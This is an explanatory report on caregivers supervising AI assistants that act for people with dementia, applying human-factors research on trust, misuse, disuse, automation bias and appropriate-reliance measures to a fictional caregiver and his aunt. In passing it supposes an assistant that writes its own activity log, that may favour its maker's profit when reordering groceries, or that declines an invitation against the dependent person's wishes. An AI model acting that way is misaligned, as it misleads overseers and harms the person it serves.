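# Caregivers supervising AI assistants: trust, misuse and disuse when the person served cannot report errors

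## The supervisor, the assistant and the person who depends on both

Some AI systems now not only give advice but also order goods, book rides, pay bills and send messages for the person they serve. When that person has dementia, is a young child, or is an adult with an intellectual disability, someone else has to set the system up and watch over it. This is usually a relative or a care worker with no technical training. Here, the assistant is the AI system, the dependent person is the one it acts for, and the supervisor is the caregiver who sets the assistant up, approves or checks what it does, and overrides it when it goes wrong.

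An able adult who uses an assistant fills most of these roles alone. A woman who has an assistant book her a train gives the instruction, sees the ticket, and is the one stranded if the date is wrong. When the user is a dependent person, the roles are split between that person and the supervisor. Instructions may come from the supervisor (a standing order for refills) or from the dependent person (a spoken request for a taxi). The supervisor does the checking, if anyone does. A mistake mostly harms the dependent person, who may not notice it, may forget it, or may be unable to tell anyone.

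A shopping tool called ShieldCart is a simple example of the three positions, although its makers do not describe it as AI. According to HomeCare's *ShieldCart Offers Free Pilot to Help Families Manage Dementia-Related Online Shopping* (2026), it consists of a browser extension on the computer of the person with dementia and a dashboard on the caregiver's phone. When the person clicks "Place order" in any online shop, the extension diverts the cart to a mock checkout and then a mock confirmation page. The caregiver receives the real order details and can place the order or ignore it. Co-founder Hanna Miller built it for her father, who had started ordering food deliveries every day and buying his grandchildren the same gifts repeatedly.

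Suppose Miller's father orders something he does need, and the caregiver ignores the order by mistake. The father has seen a confirmation page, so he thinks the order went through and has no reason to complain until the parcel fails to arrive. With dementia, he may not complain even then. The tool spares him painful confrontations by hiding that the order was not placed, which he would need to know to report the error.

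### Maria and Daniel

A more capable assistant raises the same problem on a larger scale. The people and numbers in this example are fictional. Maria has moderate dementia and lives alone. An assistant takes 100 actions a week for her. Most are messages to the pharmacy, the day centre and the family, and the rest deal with medicine refills, transport and small bills. Her nephew Daniel supervises the assistant through a phone app that lists what it has done and lets him approve or cancel some actions in advance.

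If Daniel spent one minute on each action, checking would take him an hour and forty minutes a week. He has a job, so he reads the list between other things. Now and then the assistant makes a mistake, such as paying the electricity bill twice, sending a car to the clinic on the wrong day, or refilling a tablet at a dose that the doctor has since lowered. The double payment appears on a bank statement, where Daniel will find it if he looks. The car leaves Maria waiting outside a clinic that does not expect her, and by evening she may not remember it. The refill at the wrong dose looks exactly like a correct one on Daniel's phone.

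### What is in use in late 2026, and what is still a promise

Maria's assistant is a composite whose parts are at very different stages of development. Products made for older people mostly give reminders and make conversation. ElliQ, a companion robot from Intuition Robotics, gives medication and appointment reminders and starts conversations unprompted. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) reports that ElliQ is in thousands of American homes, and the university is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with one for about eight weeks. Intuition Robotics itself reports that 95% of participants in its programme felt less lonely, but that figure does not measure how often the reminders are right. Melissa Morrow, who leads the UTMB study, says a device may work as designed and people may still not want it, which she would count as a finding.

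General-purpose assistants can spend a user's money. Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Alexa+ is now free to all Amazon Prime members on Amazon's speakers, on tablets, in an app and on the web. In July, Mehrotra (2026) described in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* the roll-out of Amazon Wallet, which lets users pay for bookings by voice. Alexa+ is a mass-market product, but carers do use Amazon's speakers in their work, and in October the British consumer body Which? published a guide for them, Crossland's *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech*.

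Care organisations have moved more slowly, at least where the dependent person is present. PYMNTS's *AI Is Stepping Up to Care for the Elderly* (2026) reports that AI already handles assessments, monitoring and care coordination in long-term care, and that the data used to train these tools underrepresent older adults. But Jeff Gray, who heads the industry group AgeTech Atlanta, told Green (2026), in *What makes AI useful for older adults?*, that providers remain wary of letting AI deal directly with the people in their care because these systems still make things up.

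Then there are products whose names or launches run ahead of the evidence:

- HealthAgent chases prescription refills and makes calls to doctors for families. The agent is a human being. A sponsored post by Clark (2026), in *HealthAgent*, explains that a human navigator does this work, with AI in the back office.
- Loved, an app that phones older people every day and keeps their families informed, launched in October. The evidence for what it does is a press release from its maker, Kindable (2026).
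- An AI-assisted medication device for people with cognitive impairment, which comes closest to Maria's case, is still in a clinical trial, according to UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026).

Many caregivers also consult chatbots for themselves. Spruill (2026), in *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs*, describes Heather Ruby, who relied on ChatGPT during her husband's cancer treatment and came to call it "Lloyd". A chatbot used this way only advises, so it falls outside the three-party arrangement, but the example shows how attached a tired caregiver can become to such a system.

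None of the care products above does everything Maria's assistant does. A family that wanted all of it today would probably adapt a general-purpose assistant themselves, with no care organisation involved. Someone like Daniel would then have to do all the supervising.

### The people who would do the supervising

Many people could be in Daniel's position. AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) reports a survey of 6,858 caregivers by AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, and the National Alliance for Caregiving. It estimates that 63 million Americans, nearly one adult in four, had cared in the past year for an adult, or for a child with a complex condition or disability. About 59 million of them were caring for an adult. Six in ten caregivers also had a job, and nearly a third were raising children at the same time. PYMNTS gives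 a lower count of nearly 23 million for a narrower group, working Americans who care for an older adult. Surveys also define care differently, so both figures are safer to treat as orders of magnitude.

Some of these caregivers look after people who can report a mistake. Dementia affects about one in ten Americans aged 65 and over, according to Carlson in *How Can AI Influence Dementia Care?* (2026). Many people who need care for other reasons can complain when something goes wrong.

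An assistant might take over tasks that caregivers already do. AARP reports that almost all caregivers help with instrumental activities of daily living, such as shopping, housework and managing money. Only 11% have had training to help with daily living, and that training covers providing the care, not supervising software that provides it.

Caregivers are also not always present. Among people who care for someone aged 50 or over, AARP finds that 74% live with the person or within 20 minutes, and that the average caregiver gives 26 hours of care a week. That leaves 142 hours a week when the average caregiver is doing something else and an assistant could be acting.

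### Two accounts from cockpits and control rooms

How people supervise machines that mostly work is a much older question than AI assistants. It belongs to human factors, which studies how people work with technology and how to design the technology, the task and the training to suit them. In an older essay on the website of HFES, the field's American society, the engineer Thomas Sheridan wrote that automation was by then common in factories, process plants, aircraft and hospitals, but was only just beginning to reach the home. The human role in those workplaces had shifted. The European Union Agency for Railways describes the change as one from active control to passive observation, and warns that people can keep up the necessary attention only for so long.

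Two papers in the journal *Human Factors* supply most of the vocabulary for what goes wrong. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, then at the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, set out to explain why people use automation too much, too little or badly. Their review ranges over aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine. By automation they mean a machine's carrying out of a function that a person used to perform, which fits Maria's assistant well enough, since Daniel used to ring the pharmacy himself. They sort the failures under three names:

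- **Misuse** is relying on automation more than its performance warrants, which includes failing to monitor it. Daniel stops reading the list.
- **Disuse** is ignoring, overriding or abandoning automation that would have helped. Daniel switches the assistant off after one bad taxi booking and goes back to doing everything by phone.
- **Abuse** is automating a task without regard for what this does to the people who must supervise it. A company automates whatever it can and leaves Daniel with the remainder.

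Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe a failing of designers and managers, not the mistreatment of a dependent person, and they hold that it can itself promote misuse and disuse. They also say that trust, workload and risk all influence whether a person uses automation, but that it is hard to predict what any one operator will do because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

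Seven years later, Lee and See (2004) took up one of those factors, trust, in *Trust in Automation*. Studies of trust had multiplied and seemed to contradict one another, and Lee and See wanted a single model that would reconcile them and help designers encourage appropriate reliance. They open with cases of too much reliance on automation and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use the word "agent" for what is trusted, which can be automation or another person that acts on the world on someone's behalf.

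Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely and when direct observation is impractical. Daniel faces both conditions, which is a reason to apply this account to caregivers.

### Where Daniel differs from a pilot

Even so, the research is based on people whose circumstances differed from Daniel's in at least four ways, and each difference could change what the two accounts predict.

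Findings about how trained operators adjust their trust may depend on knowledge that Daniel never had. An airline pilot has a licence, practice in simulators and a manual that covers known failures, while Daniel knows only what he learned about the app while installing it.

Daniel also has other duties. Pilots and plant operators juggle tasks too, so this is partly a difference of degree. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, and found that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A caregiver with a job and children routinely faces that competition, so if the finding applies to caregivers at all, it should apply more strongly. But an operator's competing tasks usually belong to the same job and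 are done in the same room as the instruments, while Daniel's are in an office across town.

Daniel also has little information about the assistant. A plant operator does not understand every detail of a controller but can usually read the temperatures and flows it is meant to control. Daniel sees only a list of completed actions, which the assistant itself may have written. He cannot inspect how it chose the dose or the date, and he has no separate measurement of what happens in Maria's home.

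The remaining difference is that Daniel may never learn of a failure. In the cockpit, ship and mill cases, the people in charge eventually did, and their trust could change in response. The pilots of the A320 were aboard it, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* missed their error for a whole day but learned of it when the ship ran aground, and bad control in a paper mill produces bad paper. If the pharmacy fills Maria's old prescription and she takes the tablets, Daniel's phone shows another completed refill. Maria is best placed to know that the tablets look different or that the car never came, but she may be unable to say so.

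## What trust is, and what it means for trust to be calibrated

Researchers define trust in different ways. Among the definitions that Lee and See collected, some treat it as an expectation, some as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some as the state of vulnerability itself. The choice matters when explaining a caregiver's behavior, because if trusting an assistant means letting it act, trust cannot explain why the caregiver lets it act.

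Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Letting the assistant act is a behaviour, which they call reliance.

### From belief to behaviour

Trust and reliance belong to different steps of a chain that Lee and See take from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, which runs from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour. Daniel has read the list on his phone for two months and believes that the assistant seldom gets a refill wrong. That belief produces an attitude, which is partly a feeling: he is comfortable leaving the refills to the assistant. The attitude leads him to form an intention to stop opening each refill before he approves it. On Tuesday he acts on that intention and approves three refills without reading them.

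How much people rely on an assistant often doesn't match how much they trust it. Daniel may trust the assistant with transport but still ring the taxi firm himself because he hasn't had a spare hour to enter the day centre's timetable. Lee and See describe operators who lack the time to engage automation they trust, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Daniel may also rely on the assistant without trusting it much, as when he has doubts about the bills but approves them because it is eleven at night and approving is easy.

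Self-confidence also affects how much people rely on automation. In experiments Lee and Neville Moray ran in the 1990s, operators who doubted their skill at running a simulated plant were more inclined to hand control to the automatic controller. Daniel cannot remember which of Maria's tablets is which, so he has a reason to approve refills that has little to do with how good the assistant is. Someone who sees only that he approves everything cannot tell which of these explanations is true.

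Experiments support distinguishing trust from reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which caregivers say they trust an assistant would therefore reveal rather little about how closely they check it.

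### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between how much Daniel trusts the assistant and how capable it is. Suppose it gets 90 of its 100 weekly actions right. If Daniel treats it as nearly infallible, he overtrusts it, in Lee and See's terms, which can lead to misuse. If he treats it as right only slightly more than half the time, he distrusts it, which can lead to disuse.

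A trusting temperament is different from overtrust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, though this still needs to be investigated.

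Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. Daniel tries another assistant that makes two mistakes in 100 actions, while Maria's makes ten. If he rates his trust in it at 9 out of 10 and his trust in Maria's at 8.5, a fivefold difference in errors changes his trust by only half a point. His resolution is poor, even if one of the scores is about right.

Functional specificity is how far his trust differs between the assistant's separate jobs. Say that Maria's week breaks down like this:

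| Job | Actions | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 60 | 1 | 98% |
| Refills | 15 | 2 | 87% |
| Transport | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Small bills | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90% |

If Daniel trusts the assistant to be right nine times in ten, his trust is calibrated to the system as a whole. But it is much too high for taxis, and he may not notice because most of what he sees is messages.

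People can be this specific in their trust under good conditions. In the plant experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But Lee and See add that specificity depends on operators' goals and the information they get. Daniel gets one list from one app with one name, and nothing in it prompts him to form four separate levels of trust.

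Temporal specificity is how quickly trust responds to changes in the assistant or its circumstances. On Thursday the doctor lowers one of Maria's doses. Until someone enters the new dose, the assistant is worse at refills, even though its software hasn't changed, and Daniel's trust should drop the same day.

In practice, trust lags behind changes in a system. In Lee and Moray's analysis of their plant data, trust followed a roughly exponential curve after a fault, with the largest effect at once and the rest tailing off. The speed depends on a time constant, which differs between people and systems. If Daniel's time constant were three weeks, about 37% of the gap between his old trust and the new level would remain three weeks after a change, and about 5% after nine weeks. This assumes he learns of the change, and with Maria he may not.

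Some researchers now try to compute calibration while a system runs. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the second from the first. A large positive gap counts as overtrust. If Daniel's trust in Maria's assistant were 0.95 and the assistant's overall trustworthiness were 0.90, the gap of 0.05 would look well calibrated, although for transport alone the gap is 0.35. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem, because their chatbot started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task in hand. They also stress that such a system observes only signals of the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, not their actual levels.

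### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases. One is performance, which is what the automation does now and has done in the past. For Daniel, this is the list of completed actions and any complaints or phone calls that have resulted from them.

Process is how the automation works and whether that suits the situation. Suppose Daniel knew that the assistant copies each dose from the previous refill without checking the doctor's current prescription. He would know in advance that it will fail the first time a dose changes, which he could not have learned from seeing fifty correct refills. A caregiver who cannot inspect the system mostly lacks this basis for trust.

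Purpose covers why the designers built the automation and whether Daniel is using it for what they intended. A family that adapts a general shopping assistant to handle prescriptions is using it for something its designers did not intend, even if it shops well. In trust between people, the same basis covers loyalty and goodwill. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own, but they argue that it embodies those of its designers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws a related distinction between trust in competence and trust in alignment, and applies both to the assistant and to the company behind it.

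Good performance cannot settle doubts about an AI system's purpose. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict people's future illnesses and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, customers have reason to distrust it, because the insurer makes more money when the system predicts more illness. Similarly, if the maker of Maria's assistant earns a share of each purchase, there is reason to ask whether the assistant is serving her or its maker each time it reorders her groceries, even if every order so far has been sensible.

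People do not acquire the three bases of trust in a fixed order. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray, operators who read a description of what a controller was for trusted its purpose highly before they had much experience of its performance. Daniel was in the same position on his first evening, when he had a product page but no track record to go on. People also infer one basis from another. After two months of correct refills, Daniel may wrongly conclude that the assistant is checking the doctor's records.

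Lee and See think trust is sturdy when it rests on several bases but can collapse quickly when it rests on one. Daniel's trust rests on a performance record he sees only in part and a statement of purpose written by the seller. By their account it should be fragile, though he may never encounter anything that would break it.

### Why feeling gets the largest part

Lee and See describe three routes from information to trust. On the analytic route, Daniel would work out the odds by counting the assistant's mistakes by type, then weigh the harm each type does against the time he saves. Lee and See regard this as a useful standard for what trust ought to be but a poor description of how people form it, because even experts seldom calculate this way.

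The analogical route is easier. Daniel puts the assistant in a category he already knows, such as apps from large companies, and trusts it as much as he trusts the others. Reputation and gossip also influence trust this way. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms had made people slower to respond to warnings, and a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown. If another relative at the day centre strongly recommends the same assistant, that may increase Daniel's trust more than a month of lists.

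Trust also forms through feelings, such as relief at a quiet evening or shock when the electricity company rings about a double payment. Lee and See hold that trust is ultimately an affective response, and that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. If Daniel already likes the assistant, he will check its list less carefully and judge what he finds more favourably.

They give two main reasons. The first is that people rarely have the time or knowledge to build a full picture of a complex system, so emotions guide their limited attention. The second is evidence from neuroscience. Patients with damage to one region of the prefrontal cortex can reason and remember normally but make bad decisions, apparently because they lack the emotional signals that guide other people. In a gambling task, healthy players began to sweat slightly before risky choices, and to avoid them, before they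 could say which choices were risky, while the patients kept choosing immediate gains.

This is good evidence that emotion matters to decisions, but weaker evidence about automation, because gambling tasks do not involve supervising a machine. A brain-imaging study that Lee and See also cite found that cooperating with a computer activated only one of the two regions active when people cooperated with each other. Lee and See conclude only that emotional reactions "may be a critical element of trust". Still, one would hardly expect a tired caregiver with no technical knowledge to decide analytically whether to trust an assistant.

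The players in the gambling task had one advantage over Daniel: they took the losses from their own bad choices, and their warning feeling grew out of those losses. When the assistant sends a car on the wrong day, Maria is left standing outside the clinic, and nothing interrupts Daniel's afternoon.

### Whose goals, and whose risk

In Lee and See's definition, the person who trusts also has the goals and is vulnerable. That is a fair simplification for a pilot on board the plane, but in Maria's home no one person holds all three roles.

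Daniel wants Maria to be safe and well, and he also wants his evenings back. Maria wants some things that Daniel doesn't think about much, such as seeing her friend at the day centre. If the assistant declines an invitation on her behalf because transport would be complicated, it serves one of Daniel's goals at the expense of one of hers. We therefore have to decide whose goals count before we can judge how capable the assistant is and how much trust in it would be calibrated. Because the assistant acts for Maria, it makes sense to count mainly her goals, but Daniel's trust will tend to depend on how well it serves his own.

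Daniel is also vulnerable, because he has to recover the double payment and will blame himself if Maria is taken ill. His attitude therefore still qualifies as trust in Lee and See's sense. But he and Maria face different risks from the same software. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes this point about credit scoring, where the loan officer risks a borrower who defaults and the applicant risks losing a loan they deserve. The officer could be justified in trusting the system even if the applicant has good reason to fear it.

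The split also affects how much Daniel checks, even when his trust is perfectly calibrated. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *H* the harm to Maria if it goes through, and *c* the burden on Daniel of checking it, and assume that a check always finds the mistake. If we count the effects on both people, a check is worthwhile when *pH* > *c*. If Daniel feels only a fraction *w* of Maria's harm, he will think it worthwhile only when *pwH* > *c*.

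In an example with invented numbers, one action in ten is wrong, a mistake harms Maria as much as losing an hour would, and a check takes Daniel a minute. Each check prevents six minutes of harm on average, so he should do it. But if he feels only a tenth of her loss, a check spares him the equivalent of 0.6 minutes and takes a full minute, so he skips it. He skips it even though he knows exactly how often the assistant is wrong.

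Lee and See's model allows for this, because perceived risk and effort shape the intention to rely along with trust, but it does not separate the person who makes the effort from the person who bears the risk. Lee and Erin Chiou later revised the account to put more emphasis on the relationship between people and the automation. Many caregivers feel a relative's harm as keenly as their own, or more so. For a caregiver who feels very guilty, *w* may be above one, which would push them towards checking everything or giving up the assistant. Better information about the assistant corrects *p* but does not change *w*.

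One tradition holds that Maria cannot really trust the assistant at all. Paaßen and colleagues draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished risk, which people take on by their own decisions, from danger, which comes from outside. A sailor who chooses to cross the Atlantic runs the risk of pirates, while a slave forced aboard the same ship is in danger from them. For Luhmann, only risk calls for trust. Paaßen and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. On their view, the people who use a system take a risk and the people it affects are exposed to a danger, so it makes no sense to ask the people affected for trust.

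That seems too quick for Maria, for two reasons. First, she does decide some things. When she asks the assistant for a taxi, she takes a risk in Luhmann's sense if she roughly understands what she is asking for, and dementia usually erodes that understanding gradually. Second, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which a person can have without deciding anything. Maria may feel safe or uneasy with the assistant even if Daniel chose it and she cannot switch it off.

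Maria's attitude also has practical effects. If she distrusts the car that arrives, she may refuse to get in, however well calibrated Daniel's trust is. Her unease may also be the only sign from inside the home that something is wrong. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) reports that people subject to an AI's decisions are thought to care less about how it works than about why, and may find those decisions hard to contest. If Maria is uneasy because the assistant seems to work for Daniel rather than for her, lowering its error rate won't address her concern.

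Her trust, though, is poor evidence that the assistant is reliable. She may be content because it is good, or because she has forgotten the afternoon outside the clinic. Daniel should look into it if she distrusts the assistant, but he shouldn't stop checking just because she is content.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Attitudes predict behaviour only loosely, so recent research on AI advice often measures behaviour directly. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting what the AI gets right and rejecting what it gets wrong. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 actions in one week, Daniel has to approve or reject each one before it goes ahead, and an observer knows which were right.

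| | Daniel approves | Daniel blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions | 89 | 1 | 90 |
| Wrong actions | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The approval rate, 96%, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of how well Daniel tells right actions from wrong ones. A supervisor who blocked four actions at random would have the same rate and stop only 0.4 wrong ones on average (4 × 10/100). Daniel stopped three. Random blocking would stop three or more in only about one week in 350, so he can distinguish them to some extent.

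*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that for any given rate of following the AI, accuracy can fall anywhere within a range. A supervisor who approves 96 actions and blocks four could handle 94 correctly, if all four blocked actions were wrong, or only 86, if all four were right. Daniel handles 92 correctly. Blocking four at random would give about 87, which is worse than the 90 he would get by approving everything.

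Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people often cannot tell which of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and so follow bad advice or override good advice. This limits the hoped-for benefit of a human in the loop, which is that the person will override the AI's wrong recommendations.

The figures are more informative when split by whether the AI was right. Daniel approves seven of the ten wrong actions and blocks one of the 90 right ones. His numbers are invented, but real participants do not always do much better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. Explanations still raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, so a single score can improve while people get no better at spotting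 mistakes.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, saw a further problem. When Daniel approves a correct refill, he may have relied on the assistant, or he may have been about to order the same thing himself. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide first, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. In their experiment, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, 16 reviews each, with advice that was wrong half the time. Two ratios come out of this design:

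- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Each ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal for both. Suppose Daniel wrote down what he would do before looking at each proposal. On the 90 right actions, he would have been wrong eight times, and he switched to the assistant's action in seven of those, so his RAIR is 7/8, or 0.88. On the ten wrong actions, he would have been right five times. He kept to his own choice in three of those and followed the assistant into error in the other two, so his RSR is 3/5, or 0.60.

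The ratios need to stay separate because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The examples made people easier to persuade, whether or not the AI was right.

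Suppose Daniel would have made the same mistakes as the assistant on the other five wrong actions. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. Leaving them out is correct for measuring Daniel's reliance, but it omits half of the wrong actions that affect Maria.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also count only disagreements, of which Daniel has 13. He sides with the assistant in nine, so his reliance level is 69%, far below his approval rate of 96%. Guo and colleagues then divide the loss into two parts. If all mistakes are equally serious and Daniel's screen shows enough to settle every case, an ideal supervisor would side with the assistant eight times and get all 13 right. Someone who sided with it nine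 times could get at most 12 right, and Daniel gets ten. He therefore loses one case by siding with the assistant too often and two by siding with it on the wrong occasions. Telling him to be more sceptical would address only the smaller loss.

Guo and colleagues compare people's performance with how well a perfectly rational person could do with the same information. If Daniel's phone does not show that the doctor has lowered the dose, a perfectly rational supervisor may also approve the old dose. Calling Daniel's approval over-reliance would then blame him for a gap in the information he was given.

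A family probably could not use these measures as they stand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty had participants decide before they saw the AI's advice, and twenty used people without special expertise in the task, often paid online workers. In every approach they describe, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision. An assistant that acts unless someone stops it does not fit that design. Some of its actions also have no right answer for an observer to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and the same is true of a message to Maria's sister.

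Deciding all 100 actions in advance would also give Daniel back the work the assistant was supposed to take over. He could instead decide a random ten in advance each week and have a pharmacist or the day centre tell him afterwards what the right answers were. But on the figures above, the assistant is wrong and Daniel would have been right in only one action in 20, so a sample of ten would yield one such case every two weeks on average. Collecting ten cases would take about 20 weeks, and the assistant may well have been updated by then.

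## Misuse: relying too much and checking too little

Daniel approved seven of the ten wrong actions in that invented week. He could have done so in two different ways. On Tuesday he approved a refill without opening it. On Friday he opened one, remembered that the clinic had written about a lower dose, and approved the old dose anyway because he assumed the app had newer information than he did.

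Parasuraman and Riley count both failures of monitoring and biased decisions as misuse, since both result from relying too much on automation. Researchers now usually call the monitoring failures complacency and the biased decisions automation bias.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes the definition of complacency used by the American system for reporting aviation incidents: self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". That definition is too narrow for caregivers, since someone who skips the list because a child is crying isn't self-satisfied. Here complacency means not checking enough, though it is hard to say how much checking is enough.

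Automation bias means following a system even when other evidence contradicts it, or missing a problem because the system did not point it out. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment with 30 maritime studies students that produced something close to this bias. Some students had to enter readings from the faulty parts of a ship's systems before a computer would diagnose the fault, while others got the diagnosis automatically. Both groups got the same advice, but the students who got it automatically took more wrong actions. One plausible reason is that entering the readings made the other students look at the evidence.

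In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on attention. A person can have contradicting evidence on the screen and still not take it in. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. So a caregiver who resolves to be more careful may not do much better.

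### What makes people stop looking

Parasuraman and Riley say that monitoring depends mainly on workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how noticeable the signs of its state are.

Workload may matter more than trust. Gawron describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation, which the analysts counted separately, was less common. If the same holds for caregivers, many of those who stop reading the list do so because they are busy with work or cooking, not because they trust the assistant too much.

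Even professionals who are paying attention miss more failures when the signs are subtle. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, researchers made the autopilot fail during final approaches. Pilots missed five of 216 failures (about 2%) when the autopilot drifted slowly off course, but 39 of 216 (18%) when it stopped controlling the aircraft. They missed fewer when a caution light came on.

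In a later study, 24 pilots took between one and five seconds to respond to a violent roll. They took from 13 seconds to more than four minutes to respond when the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly from the correct reading. This second failure is the closest to Maria's refill, because the display the pilot would normally check was itself wrong.

### The monitoring experiments

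The effect of reliability and consistency is less obvious. In the best-known test, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine handled a third task, detecting and correcting system malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

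The experimenters varied how many malfunctions the routine missed. According to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, the routine consistently dealt with 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and 56.25% for others, while for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine alternated.

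According to Prinzel, the two groups whose automation had constant reliability monitored it equally badly, even though one group's routine missed 44% of malfunctions and the other's missed only one in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency, rather than the level of reliability, was the main influence on monitoring. Gawron describes a later experiment by Parasuraman's group that complicates this conclusion, because people caught fewer failures the more reliable the automation was. Both results suggest that someone whose assistant is right nine times in ten, week after week, is likely to miss its errors.

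In another version of the 1993 experiment, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

That contrast helps to explain an earlier result. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, with or without an aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. Participants responded more slowly to the first failure than to the second, which is the reverse of what growing complacency would produce. Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to the short session and the single task. The single task is a much better explanation. The session length is a weak one, because participants in their own study became complacent within 20 minutes.

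People can still monitor poorly when they have nothing else to do. Electronics360 reports an experiment by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University in which 60 drivers watched for hazards that a simulated, partly automated car could not detect. They did not have to steer, brake or accelerate. Over a 40-minute drive, their accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, and most failed to notice vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or were intruding into their lane.

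Several repeats suggest that the 1993 result was not a quirk of its set-up:

- In 1997 the same researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, in case people had missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Prinzel reports that monitoring was still poor when reliability was constant.
- In experiments that Gawron summarises, participants who watched for engine malfunctions by hand caught 70% of them. When automation did the watching and they supervised it, they caught less than 40% of the malfunctions. Pilots caught less than 60%.
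- Robert Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, which is closer to real equipment. Many participants missed the one failure, particularly when it came late.

The pilots missed more than four in ten failures despite their training and professional duty to monitor. There is no reason to expect an untrained family caregiver to do better.

Older studies disagree about whether automation makes people worse at catching failures. In 1977, Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling all, some or none of the flight. The pilots missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand. Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found the opposite in a simpler tracking task, where people in control noticed failures sooner and more accurately than people who only watched.

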